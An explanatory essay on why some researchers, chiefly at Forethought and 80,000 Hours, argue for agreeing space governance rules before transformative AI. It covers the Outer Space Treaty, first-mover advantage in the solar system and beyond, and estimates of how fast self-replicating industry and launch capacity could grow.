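# Space Governance as a Priority in Preparing for Transformative AI

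## Space governance and transformative AI: the background

Space governance is the set of treaties, laws, institutions and norms that determine who may do what beyond Earth, and who may own or use what is there. Most people who work on it deal with present problems such as satellite traffic, debris and the legal status of lunar mining. Since about 2020, a much smaller group has argued that governments should agree on at least some rules for space before transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They argue that after that point, the potential gains from space will be enormous and whoever is ahead will have little reason to bargain.

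### From AI research to off-world industry

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the fullest explanation of why progress in AI should make asteroids urgent. William MacAskill, a moral philosopher, and Fin Moorhouse wrote the paper for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. They expect AI research to lead towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. They expect an intelligence explosion on the way there, a period in which AI does most research, so decades of technical progress happen in years or months.

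MacAskill and Moorhouse's case for the explosion is mainly arithmetic. At the rates they saw in early 2025, the computing power available for running AI models grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the work each unit of it could do at the same level of ability grew roughly tenfold. Together, these allow the number of AI "researchers" to grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. AI research effort should therefore overtake human effort very quickly once the two are equal. They calculate that fitting a century of progress into a decade would take at least a 600-fold rise in research effort over the ten years. They raise this to 10,000-fold because some experiments can't be sped up and laboratories need equipment as well as ideas. Their conservative scenario, in which training runs have stopped growing and AI does not speed up its own improvement, still gives a ten-million-fold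 rise. Their allowance for physical bottlenecks is a guess, but on their model it would have to be a thousand times too small to overturn the conclusion.

Building factories on the Moon would take a second step beyond research, the industrial explosion, a period of very fast growth in physical production once robots and automated factories can build more of themselves. Forethought thinks output could then double every few years or even every few months. Humanity's energy production equals only about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so there is room for a good deal of growth on the planet. But about thirteen doublings of energy production would use up all of that sunlight, and Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the energy the Sun emits. An economy that kept doubling would soon have strong reasons to seek off-world resources, meaning energy, materials and locations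 beyond Earth, from sunlight in orbit to asteroids and other star systems.

The outer limit of those resources is the cosmic endowment, all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. It is finite because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that it contains about 10 billion galaxies with around 100 billion stars each, or about 10²¹ stars.

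The paper lists space among the "grand challenges" of the intelligence explosion, meaning developments whose handling makes a large difference to the value of present and future life. The list also includes AI takeover, new weapons, extreme concentrations of power and the treatment of digital minds. A grand challenge need not be about AI. Space is included because AI may bring it forward, so that institutions built for slower change have to deal with it in a hurry. The paper does not claim that space matters more than the other challenges.

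### How the idea developed

Earlier versions of the proposal had much less to do with AI. In January 2020, Tobias Baumann published a post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out where their effort does the most good). The forum lists the post as further reading on space governance. Baumann called the subject important, tractable and neglected, and thought it urgent because agreements are hard to enforce once the parties live light years apart. Baumann suggested that people might begin settling other planets in the coming centuries. The post discussed AI largely through the objection that, if transformative AI arrives soon and powerful AI systems do not abide by old laws, work on AI would do more good than work on space law. Baumann replied that laws might last anyway, especially if the transition is gradual and involves many actors.

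Moorhouse wrote the profile *Space governance*, which has since been updated, in February 2022 for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to work on large global problems. It describes two ways early rules could matter. In one, settlements spread over a century or longer, and founding documents shape them much as the US Constitution shaped a country whose population grew more than a hundredfold. In the other, people launch self-replicating probes over a short period, and those probes settle most of the places anyone will ever settle. The profile calls this reasoning very speculative, and 80,000 Hours lists space governance among the problems it only sometimes recommends working on.

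The 2025 paper changed the expected timing. If AI can fit a century of technological progress into a decade, the burst of probes could come within the careers of people now negotiating space law, and Baumann's objection becomes the main reason to start early. In August 2025, MacAskill developed the point in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, which recommends delaying large-scale resource extraction and settlement to keep options open. Forethought assigned staff to the subject in 2026. Its *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* describes a six-month research fellowship on space governance, with three full-time scholars and the equivalent of one or two more people in support and research, including space lawyers, and lists some first policy ideas. It also expresses much less confidence in space than in the other projects it recommends, because space might become relevant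 only late in an intelligence explosion.

The literature is small and its writers overlap. Moorhouse wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, MacAskill wrote the August essay, and both co-wrote the 2025 paper. Agreement among these texts is therefore weak evidence that the argument has survived independent scrutiny.

### The law that already exists

Any future agreement on space governance will have to start from the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which has more than 110 parties, including every major space power. Three of its articles matter most here.

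Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bans states from appropriating outer space, the Moon and other celestial bodies, whether by claiming sovereignty or "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". A state therefore may not annex the Moon or gradually acquire it by building on it.

Under Article VI, a state is internationally responsible for its national activities in space, including those of "non-governmental entities", and must authorise and continually supervise them. This plainly covers companies, although the treaty does not use the word "private" and Sandler (2025) writes in *Governing Outer Space*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, that it does not mention private actors. Article VI also bears on Article II, which bans "national" appropriation. If a government is responsible for its companies' activities, a corporate land claim that it protected would look very much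 like a claim by the government itself.

Under Article VIII, the country that registers a space object, called the state of registry, keeps jurisdiction and control over it while it is in space. A satellite full of computers therefore stays under that country's law, whichever countries it passes over.

This leaves open who owns material extracted in space. No state may own an asteroid, but a company might still own the ore it removes, just as a fishing company owns its catch though nobody owns the high seas. The United States takes that position, and a 2015 law gives its nationals the right to possess, transport, use and sell the space resources they recover. Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017, as did the United Arab Emirates in 2023. In 2020 NASA, the US space agency, awarded contracts to the Japanese firm ispace and its Luxembourg subsidiary to collect and sell lunar soil. Sandler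 reads this as a signal that such cross-border sales might already count as lawful in practice. Some states and legal scholars hold that these national laws conflict with the treaty. Others would accept extraction if miners had to share the proceeds. The 1979 Moon Agreement was meant to settle the question, but no spacefaring power ratified it.

The disagreement hardly matters for a few kilograms of lunar soil, but it matters a great deal for an industry that could dismantle a whole asteroid or fill the best orbits around the Sun with solar collectors. At some scale "use" must become appropriation, and the treaty does not define that scale. Forethought suggests that lawyers could usefully clarify this while the amounts are still small.

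Recent efforts to add to the treaty have mostly relied on voluntary measures. The Artemis Accords, which the United States launched in 2020, are non-binding principles for lunar exploration. They interpret Article II as compatible with resource extraction and provide for "safety zones" around operations on the Moon. Sandler counted fifty-nine signatories in December 2025. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review notes that China and Russia are not among them. The two countries have announced a joint lunar programme with its own framework.

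The other channel is the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), where over a hundred member states discuss new rules. It produced voluntary guidelines on the long-term sustainability of space activities in 2019, and one of its working groups is making slow progress on the law of space resources. Officials at several national space agencies told Sandler that costs and benefits influence how far they apply the guidelines more than any legal duty does. The treaty has a similar weakness. *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves* (Barentine and Venkatesan, 2026) describes its enforcement mechanisms as weak and its accountability as ultimately dependent on the parties' goodwill.

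Part of the case for acting now was that new law was expected soon. In March 2025, Forethought thought major new agreements on outer space were likely by around 2027. Nine months later, Sandler found that treaty-making had stalled and saw no viable way to make even widely accepted norms binding. The two judgements are hard to reconcile, and Sandler's rests on a closer look at the diplomacy, including interviews with officials.

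### Earth orbit, the solar system and other stars

Writers on this subject often say "space" when their evidence concerns only one part of it. According to 80,000 Hours, the cost of launching a kilogram fell from roughly $50,000 on the Space Shuttle to less than $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket. Cheaper launches explain why orbit is filling up and why space lawyers are busy, but they don't show whether anyone could hold a distant star system. Similarly, the 10²¹ stars of the cosmic endowment make a rule on lunar mining urgent only if that rule would carry over to them. Forethought distinguishes three things that could be regulated: what goes into orbit, the use of resources elsewhere in the solar system, and the use of resources beyond it.

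Nearly all space activity is in Earth orbit, where the lowest band held more than 10,000 satellites by mid-2025. One argument for better rules there doesn't depend on AI. Armed forces rely on satellites for early warning of missile launches, and a country that suddenly lost them would be much less sure whether it was under attack, which makes escalation more likely. The AI argument concerns orbital data centres, which are satellites or groups of satellites carrying computers that run or train AI models. Forethought thinks these could affect who leads the AI race and whether a treaty on AI is feasible. The articles on state responsibility and registry are the most relevant legal provisions here. Article II is less relevant because an operator can run a satellite without claiming any territory.

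The first-mover argument applies to the rest of the solar system. Whoever first builds self-replicating industry beyond Earth might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals if they choose. They might gain it without violence and arguably without breaking international law, so Article II and the dispute over extracted material are central here. The treaty's drafters seem to have been thinking mainly of the Moon. Forethought points out that the text keeps referring to the Moon "and other celestial bodies", although those other bodies hold vastly more resources. Proposals to divide or share resources before anyone knows who will lead apply most directly to this zone, though negotiators could extend them farther out.

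Other star systems contain almost everything in the cosmic endowment, and the worry there is lock-in, an outcome that becomes very hard to reverse. A civilisation that already has industry around the Sun may need relatively little energy to reach them. Forethought estimates that sending ten billion one-kilogram probes at 99% of the speed of light would take a minimum of less than a minute of the Sun's output; the kinetic energy alone is about fourteen seconds' worth. It also suspects that a settled star system would be easier to defend than to attack, in which case the first division of the stars might last. Policing would be slow at best, since a message to the nearest star and its reply take more than eight years. Calls for a moratorium on interstellar launches apply to this zone, and the argument for leaving the decision to better-informed successors mostly does too.

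Governments might find it easier to agree about the stars than about the Moon. 80,000 Hours suggests that a government has little to lose by being generous with gains that would arrive long after it has gone, but concedes that this may not hold in practice. Rules for the nearer zones could also affect the stars indirectly, since Forethought thinks decisions about asteroid mining could set the pattern for everything farther out. Much of the case for caring about today's space mining law rests on that possibility, but there is little direct evidence for it because no legal rule has ever had to apply so far away.

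## Whether an early lead in space could become permanent

Much of the urgency in the case for early rules comes from the claim that a short lead in space could last indefinitely. MacAskill and Moorhouse make that claim in Forethought's 2025 paper, in one paragraph about the solar system and another about the stars. Their first-mover argument has four premises:

1. The energy and materials beyond Earth dwarf everything on it.
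2. One country or company may reach them well before anyone else.
3. Whoever takes them can hold them.
4. Industry built on them keeps growing until a temporary technological lead has become lasting dominance, possibly without any fighting or any clear breach of law.

If all four held, the leader would gain a decisive strategic advantage. They are not equally strong, and some of the evidence for them applies to distant stars but not to asteroids.

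### How much there is to take

The arithmetic behind the first premise is simple. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius R of 6,371 kilometres at a distance d of about 150 million kilometres. It therefore catches a fraction πR²/4πd² of the Sun's light, which is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion. The paper's figure of "two-billionths" is more than four times too high if taken literally, but this doesn't affect the argument. The Sun emits about 22 trillion times the energy that people now produce. Energy production would match Earth's share of the sunlight after thirteen doublings, and the Sun's whole output after another thirty-one.

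Heat would also limit growth on Earth. Forethought calculates that fusion plants producing half as much power as the sunlight reaching Earth would warm the planet by tens of degrees. Industry in space would not warm the Earth. Even with the energy available there, output would rise a billionfold only if the supply of materials kept up. Asteroids, moons and other planets hold far more of the elements that are scarce on Earth, but nobody has yet run a factory on any of them.

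### Who gets there first

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, asks whether a country could take more than 99% of the solar system's energy without already producing more than 99% of the world's output. Davidson finds a winner-takes-all race plausible but does not try to settle the matter. One reason to doubt this outcome is that a country with 60% of world output should be able to build about 60% of the solar collectors, and the others have every reason to build the rest, because they can see what will happen if they don't. Expansion into space would then leave each country's share unchanged.

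In a simple model, two rivals have self-replicating industry that doubles at the same rate, neither interferes with the other, and both expand until they have claimed the whole solar system. If the leader's industry doubles n times before the rival starts from the same initial size, the leader ends up with a share of 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ + 1). The leader gets two-thirds of the solar system with a head start of one doubling, 89% with three, and just over 99% with seven. The effect of a one-year lead therefore depends on the doubling time. The leader would get two-thirds of the solar system if industry doubled every year, and nearly all of it if industry doubled every month.

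The rival could still cancel a lead of seven doublings, but it would have to launch 128 times as much equipment as the leader did. A large country might well manage that if the leader began with a few shiploads, but not once the leader's industry had outgrown the rival's whole economy. The lead is easiest to reverse early on, when the leader's activity may look like ordinary asteroid mining.

A leader might also try to keep rivals on the ground. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) analyzes one method, filling low orbit with debris after getting one's own equipment out. A rocket spends only about eight minutes in the crowded zone, so its present chance of a mission-ending collision is about one in two million. If a runaway chain of collisions made the zone 500,000 times as dangerous, a rocket would meet 0.25 lethal fragments on average, and about 78% of launches would get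 through. A rival would then need 28% more launches to achieve the same number of successes.

Deliberately scattered grit is a bigger threat. Forethought's formula treats every millimetre-sized grain as lethal. By that formula, about 6,000 tonnes of grit, less than half the mass of everything now in orbit, would bring the average to one fatal hit per launch. But shielding would stop many of the grains, and drag would keep pulling them down, so the attacker would have to keep replacing them. Putting thousands of tonnes in place quickly or secretly would also be hard. Debris would probably make leaving Earth more expensive but not impossible. The note is rough, though, and Forethought accepts that other ways of blocking launches might work better.

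### Holding asteroids and holding stars

The paper's claim that defenders have the advantage concerns star systems. Within the solar system, attackers may have the advantage. Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space*, a paper in a US Air Force journal, that advances in weapons, spacecraft mobility and the tracking of objects in space all favour the attacker and make conflict more likely. The same worry applies in the asteroid belt. Light takes at most about 35 minutes to get there from Earth, so an attacker would know fairly well where a target was, and a mine or a large array of collectors cannot easily dodge. A first mover probably could not hold the asteroids by defence alone and would have to deter its rivals or outbuild them.

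A civilisation that already commands much of the Sun's output would need little of it to reach the stars. A probe of mass m has kinetic energy (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). At 99% of the speed of light, γ is about 7.09, so a one-kilogram probe needs 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules and ten billion of them need 5.5 × 10²⁷. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second, so the fleet needs the 14 seconds of output mentioned earlier. It would still need less than a minute's output if the launchers were only 25% efficient. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that such probes could reach the ten nearest star systems in around a decade and most reachable galaxies in 30 billion years.

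Ten billion probes is only one for each reachable galaxy, so each would have to start a line of copies that spread across some 100 billion stars. Sending a separate probe from here to every one of the 10²¹ stars would take about 45,000 years of the Sun's entire output. The 14-second figure also leaves out the energy needed to stop. A probe that brakes with a rocket has to carry the fuel. Even a perfect rocket, which turned all its fuel into light, would have to set out with 14 kilograms for every kilogram it delivered. That raises the energy needed to a little over three minutes of the Sun's output. Real rockets would do much worse, so probes that relied on them would have to travel more slowly. The Sun could still supply enough energy, but nobody knows whether a one-kilogram machine could start an industry.

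The difficulty of braking is also one of the main reasons to expect settlers to keep what they reach. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains that an invasion fleet cannot count on finding anything at its destination to slow it down, so it must carry fuel for braking and more fuel to accelerate that fuel. The first settlers need this extra fuel too, but they don't face defenders when they arrive.

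Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours presents a fuller case from the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who imagines a war between two neighbouring civilisations that each use every star in their own galaxy. The attacker's lasers arrive without warning, and a galaxy's worth of them might deliver 10³⁵ watts, enough to blow Earth apart in about a millisecond. But the attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive, so it will miss anything that keeps changing course. Projectiles can steer as they approach, but at 90% of the speed of light they arrive some 250,000 years after the light from their launch, and the defender only has to nudge them off course, which takes far less energy than launching them did. Invasion ships are visible for thousands of years as they brake, and must then fight a whole civilisation's industry at the end of supply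 lines millions of light years long.

This reasoning assumes that no weapon or engine can exceed what known physics allows. It also assumes that the defender is technologically mature and has used some energy to scatter its people and machines among billions of moving habitats, because planets and collectors around fixed stars would be easy targets. Finally, it assumes that the attacker wants territory. An attacker that only wanted to destroy the other side might not care that the war used more resources than it could gain.

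Distance matters most, and neighbouring stars are several hundred thousand times closer than the galaxies in Millidge's example. A projectile from the nearest star, 4.2 light years away, would give less than six months' warning at 90% of the speed of light. Dodging lasers still looks feasible because the attacker's aim would be more than eight years out of date, and in that time an acceleration of one ten-millionth of Earth's gravity could move a habitat tens of millions of kilometres. But a young colony with a single factory on a single asteroid has few of a mature defender's advantages. If a rival's probe arrived a few months later, the two might fight on nearly equal terms. Defence dominance therefore protects the first group to become established, which may not be the first to land.

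If defenders do win, each galaxy would probably stay with the civilisation that first settled it, because conquest would use up more resources than it gained. Wiblin concludes that a settlement phase of a few million years would determine almost the entire long-run allocation of the universe's resources. This would fix the borders, but the rulers, laws and values inside them could still change, because defences against outsiders don't prevent a revolution, a sale or a gradual change of mind.

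### Dominance without a fight

Forethought offers one historical example of territorial gains leading to lasting power. Russia grew from a modest tsardom in the mid-1500s to an empire by 1900, partly through better military technology, and the modern state remains powerful largely because of the land it inherited. The paper says Russia's territory grew fiftyfold, which looks too high for those dates. Common estimates put its area at a little under 3 million square kilometres in the 1530s and about 22 million in 1900, roughly an eightfold increase. Fiftyfold would fit a start in the mid-1400s. The example still supports the claim that such gains can last, since Russia kept Siberia through the revolution of 1917 and the collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991.

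The Russian case has serious weaknesses as a guide to space. Russia took inhabited land, often by force, whereas a leader in space would supposedly dominate without military action or making anyone else poorer in absolute terms. Land also did not make Russia dominant. In 1900 it had the largest unbroken territory of any state but weaker industry than Britain, Germany or the United States, and in 1905 it lost a war to Japan. Russia also did not keep all its land, selling Alaska in 1867 and losing fourteen Soviet republics in 1991. One difference does favour the argument. Holdings in space might compound in a way that Russia's never did, because solar collectors can power the machines that build more collectors.

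Peaceful dominance also depends on rivals not intervening. In the same paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a power about to lose its position may go to war while it still has the advantage, and a billionfold prize would give it a strong reason to. They think clearer law would help even if no court could enforce it, because other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could if an exclusive grab plainly broke international law. The Outer Space Treaty sets no threshold at which use becomes appropriation, so those countries might not agree that a breach had occurred until it was too dangerous to intervene.

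### Whether Earth decides it first

A more basic objection is that one country or company may become dominant before anyone builds much beyond Earth. In Forethought's August 2025 essay, MacAskill writes that superintelligence plausibly confers a decisive strategic advantage by itself, if only because superintelligent labour would quickly make up more than 99% of the economy. A country or company in that position would take the asteroids as a result of the dominance it already had.

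Davidson shows how this might happen through growth alone. Economies have recently grown roughly exponentially, so a country eight times as large as another stays eight times as large if both grow at the same rate. Once AI and robots supply the labour, a country can spend its output on more of them, which increases output further, and its growth rate rises with its size. Davidson illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k is a constant.

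Suppose one bloc has 60% of world output, another has 40%, and they neither trade with nor copy each other. Under this equation, the larger bloc's share reaches 90% when world output has grown about elevenfold and 99% when it has grown about 120-fold. By then the smaller bloc would have grown nearly threefold, but its share would have fallen to 1%. If energy use rose in step with output, the world would be using only about 1% of the sunlight that reaches Earth at that point, so all of this could happen without any factories in space.

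If other countries kept trading with one another, a leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow them, and the United States has about a quarter. Davidson thinks reaching more than half is plausible, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. (A 25% share cannot rise eightfold, so the 70% figure makes sense only if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rises eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output. Cutting off trade might temporarily reduce everyone's output to a third of its previous level, but an economy that could double in weeks would soon recover the loss.

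The spread of technology is a harder problem for the would-be leader. It has to invent things, while other countries can copy them by taking a robot apart or training their own models on its models' answers. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States. Competing American AI firms could make a great deal of money by showing German manufacturers, for example, how to build better machines in Germany, and those machines would then build the next generation there. Davidson concludes that a leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only if it made a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology at home. He doubts that the United States, as it is now, would do this, but a group that had seized power might, or an alliance that extended today's export controls on AI chips.

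Some members of such an alliance could later outgrow the others. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold an alliance together, and a single country has a government to stop parts of it from breaking away. Even one company might outgrow the rest of the world, though he considers this unlikely. If it started with $1 trillion of machinery that doubled every month, within nine months it would have more than the roughly $400 trillion that everyone else owns.

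Jordan Stone, who works on space governance and discusses it on the EA Forum, describes a contest in three stages, first for control of Earth, then of the solar system, then of other stars. Each later stage begins only if nobody has won the one before. The main prize in the solar system is a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. If no single power becomes dominant soon after superintelligence, Stone expects one to do so in space.

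That claim is conditional, and Stone concedes that the condition may not hold. Stone quotes Davidson's guess that Earth has room for so many orders of magnitude of growth that one actor would gain a decisive advantage without leaving it. Expanding into the solar system might then add little. Stone does not find it obvious that growth on Earth would be decisive, but is open to that conclusion.

The contest could stay open if different actors controlled different AI systems, or if AI became good enough to build self-replicating machines without being wise or trusted enough to settle disputes between governments. Stone also thinks a country far behind on Earth could overtake the leader by moving into space. It might use mining equipment it already had there, make an investment that others considered absurd, or build slowly and quietly while its rivals were focused on survival. This seems the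 weakest part of the case. Rivals with the same self-replicating machines would be unlikely to leave them idle, and a larger economy on Earth could send a larger first shipment once it noticed what was happening. Intelligence matters as well as energy. Stone would be frightened to own a Dyson swarm run by roughly human-level AI if someone on Earth had a superintelligence.

Stone thinks the interstellar stage doesn't matter very much, and suspects that this is a minority view, since MacAskill and Moorhouse imply that races to other stars are important. The energy figures support Stone up to a point. A fleet that needs 14 seconds of the Sun's output would take about a thousand years to launch using all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Expansion on that scale therefore has to start from industry around the Sun, and whoever dominates that industry may be able to decide who leaves. But their control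 would have to be nearly complete, because an actor with one-millionth of the Sun's output could launch the same fleet in under six months. If several powers shared the solar system peacefully, any of them could start a race to the stars, so the interstellar stage would matter.

Even if a country gains its lead on Earth, expanding into space could determine how long that lead lasts. Davidson imagines a country that produces 90% of world output because its technology is far ahead. Eventually it nears the limits of technology and stops growing, and other countries catch up. But if it has taken 90% of the solar system by then, the others will have only a ninth of its resources even once they match its technology. Going into space doesn't increase the country's share, but it may prevent the country from ever losing it. The objection that Earth comes first is therefore much stronger against the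 claim that space will determine who leads than against the claim that space could make a lead permanent.

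## How soon after transformative AI space industry could grow large

An early lead in space matters only if someone can build enough there to use it. For that to happen, better AI research would have to lead to robots that can do most physical work, then to factories that robots build and run, and then to launches cheap enough to send some of that equipment to the Moon or an asteroid. The machines there would have to make most of their successors from local material. Nobody has yet built a fully self-replicating industry even on Earth, where air and spare parts are easy to get.

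### Why factories lag behind research

In *The Industrial Explosion*, a self-described rough research note from Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) divide the process into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, for instance by watching a factory through their phones and advising each of them in real time. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could double the output of individual workers and triple it again by improving how firms are run. Office workers moving into manual jobs would double output once more. The combined gain is roughly tenfold, but it happens only once because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

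In the second stage, robots and other machines replace the human workers. Factories make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, and the whole network can build another like it, so no single robot needs to copy itself. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things at the atomic scale. They could copy themselves faster because small objects take less time to build.

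The first stage would do little on the Moon, where there are no workers to direct, though it could help people build rockets on Earth. Large-scale lunar industry needs the second stage.

Davidson and Hadshar expect all this to start after the intelligence explosion and to move more slowly at first. Office work produces plenty of data that AI can learn from, but data on physical work is expensive to collect. Robots also improve more slowly than AI algorithms. The algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robots take one to four years. Finally, robots take longer to produce in large numbers. A lab can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as training ends, but a firm with a perfect humanoid robot would still need years to make millions of them.

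### How fast machines could copy themselves

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time in two ways, both of which assume today's machines and unlimited cheap AI to run them. One compares the value of what factories produce with what the factories cost. American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (the note has "billions" instead of "trillions", but the ratio is the same). If all that output went into building more factories, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.

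The other method is to estimate how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night and is twice as productive per hour might earn $240,000, and it costs around $100,000 to make, so it would pay for itself in five months. That cost assumes existing factory space, but a robot population that kept doubling would need new factories, which take a year or two to build. Allowing for this, and for cheaper AI labour, brings the estimate back to about a year.

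The note's main text puts the first doubling at around a year, but its appendix gives "a few years". Both figures assume that all of the machines' output goes into making more machines. Modern economies invest only about a fifth of what they produce, and at that rate of investment a one-year doubling would take five years. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, though strong demand has doubled the numbers of some other goods, such as solar panels and electric cars, about every two years.

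Growth should then speed up as manufacturers gain experience. In most industries Davidson and Hadshar looked at, costs halve after production has doubled between one and ten times. They expect the robot population's growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the population, and they use biology to judge how fast growth might eventually become. Rat populations can double in about six weeks in good conditions and fruit fly populations in days, so machines with some kind of brain might eventually do the same.

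The animals show that fast copying is physically possible, but they rely on food and air that other organisms have already produced. The experience curve is also easy to extrapolate too far. Davidson and Hadshar extend it across a billionfold increase in robots, and in their most aggressive version the robot population doubles in less than a second. They acknowledge that one type of equipment that is slow to build could delay everything else.

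### Earlier plans for a lunar factory

Engineers were studying self-replicating factories long before anyone connected them with AI strategy. The mathematician John von Neumann showed in the 1940s that a machine could in principle build a complete copy of itself, including its own instructions. In 1980 a NASA summer study, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, outlined a 100-tonne "seed" factory on the Moon that would copy itself in about a year using lunar soil and sunlight. The study accepted that Earth might have to supply 4–10% of the mass in parts that are light but hard to make, such as electronics and precision instruments.

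In *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2013), Philip Metzger and colleagues proposed starting with crude equipment that people operate from Earth and improving it over several generations. In their model, 12 tonnes landed over about 20 years grow into 156 tonnes of industry, which implies a doubling time of a little over five years. Landing 41 tonnes and using faster machines brings the total to 40,000 tonnes, for a doubling time of about two years. No one has built the factories these design studies describe.

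### From one megawatt to a share of the Sun

Suppose a seed factory on the Moon starts with one megawatt of power, enough for several hundred homes. Humanity uses roughly 20 terawatts, which is 20 million times as much, so matching that would take log₂(20,000,000), or about 24 doublings. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so reaching 1% of its output would take log₂(3.8 × 10¹⁸), or about 62 doublings. The time required is the number of doublings multiplied by the doubling time. The dates below assume, purely for illustration, that the factory starts work in 2035.

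| Doubling time | 20 terawatts (24 doublings) | 1% of the Sun's output (62 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 6 years (2041) | 15.5 years (2050) |
| One year | 24 years (2059) | 62 years (2097) |
| Five years | 120 years (2155) | 310 years (2345) |

The five-year row has the most support from ordinary evidence. It is close to the recent growth of the world's robot stock and to Metzger's slower case, and it fits an economy that consumes most of what it makes. The one-year row matches the 1980 design and Davidson and Hadshar's central estimate, though that estimate is for factories on Earth. The three-month row is faster than any estimate Davidson and Hadshar give for today's machines. Growth that fast would require much better technology, and biology is the main reason to think it possible.

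The doubling time probably wouldn't stay constant, though. Suppose the first doubling takes a year, and learning halves the doubling time after every three doublings until it reaches the six weeks that rats take. The seed then reaches 20 terawatts in about seven years instead of 24. If the first doubling takes five years, the seed takes about 30 years instead of 120. So the rate of learning matters about as much as the starting speed. Much of that learning could also happen on Earth before the seed leaves, in which case the first lunar factory would start with a much shorter doubling time.

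A larger seed would save time as well, since each thousandfold increase in its size removes ten doublings.

The figures in the last column are much less certain than those in the middle one. The Moon intercepts about 13,000 terawatts of sunlight, and the seed's descendants would be using all of it after about 34 doublings. They would then have to spread to other bodies or build collectors around the Sun, and travel would slow them down. Good opportunities to fly to Mars come every 26 months, and industry that doubles every three months would double almost nine times between them. Each site can keep growing while shipments are on their way, but new sites can't open at the same pace. Missions to the outer solar system can take ten years or more, according to *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026*.

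### Getting the equipment off Earth

Launch capacity limits the size of the seed and the rate at which parts can follow it. SpaceX dominates the launch business. Its *S-1/A* (2026), the prospectus for its public share sale, reports about 650 orbital launches and 7,400 tonnes delivered to orbit between the company's founding and March 2026. Charting the Rubicon, a newsletter, took annual figures from the same filing: 1,210 tonnes in 2023, 1,700 in 2024 and 2,213 in 2025. In 2025 SpaceX flew 165 Falcon rockets and carried more than 80% of the mass the world put into orbit.

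SpaceX wants to launch a million tonnes a year with Starship, a much larger rocket designed to be fully reusable. It says this would be enough to launch 100 gigawatts of satellites carrying AI computers every year. A million tonnes is about 450 times what it launched in 2025. If its annual total kept growing by 35% a year, the average of the past two years, it would reach a million tonnes in about 2046. Even at that rate, launching 20 terawatts of equipment at the same weight per watt would take 200 years. Rockets from Earth could therefore supply the start of a very large industry in space, but most of it would have to be made from material already there.

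The price of reaching orbit has fallen far, though Falcon 9's price has not fallen recently. SpaceX cites a historical average of $18,500 per kilogram and NASA's figure of $2,700 for the first Falcon 9 in 2010. The Next Web's *SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship* (2026) still puts Falcon 9's price at $2,700 to $3,000, and gives Starship's target as $10 to $100. That target depends on recovering both stages of the rocket and reusing them quickly. The satellite analyst Tim Farrar, in a client note cited in *Starship’s path to reusability looks murky after SpaceX’s S-1* (2026), says a Starship launch without full reuse may cost $100 million, or about $1,000 per kilogram.

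Starship had flown 12 tests by May 2026. Kovac (2026), in *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*, reported a thirteenth by early August, on which the rocket deployed 20 Starlink satellites before a brief fire after splashdown. Starship was still being tested, and the Moon is harder to reach than orbit. With engines like Starship's, landing each tonne of ship and cargo there takes about four tonnes of propellant already in Earth orbit.

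### What the machines would have to import or endure

The Moon's soil contains aluminium, titanium and silicon, so local factories could plausibly make frames, wiring and simple solar panels. Chips are much harder to make because the most advanced ones need extremely pure chemicals, machines from a handful of suppliers and factories that cost tens of billions of dollars. *Pure insanity* (Gerut, 2026) describes SpaceX's plan, under which lunar factories would make the bulk of each satellite, while chips and some other materials would come from Earth.

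If launch capacity stops growing, the need to import even a small share of equipment from Earth can make growth linear instead of exponential. Launching a million tonnes a year to Earth orbit would allow at most about 200,000 tonnes of ships and cargo to land on the Moon each year. If imports made up 4% of new equipment, the lowest figure in the 1980 study, lunar industry could add five million tonnes of equipment a year. At SpaceX's planned 100 watts per kilogram, which is generous for factory machinery, that would add half a terawatt a year. Reaching 20 terawatts would take 40 years at that rate, however quickly the machines could otherwise copy themselves.

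Engineers could reduce the need for advanced chips. Motors and furnaces can run on older chips that are easier to make, and computers on Earth could handle much of the processing for machines on the Moon, since a radio signal takes only about 1.3 seconds to get there. That wouldn't work as well in the asteroid belt, where a reply can take more than an hour.

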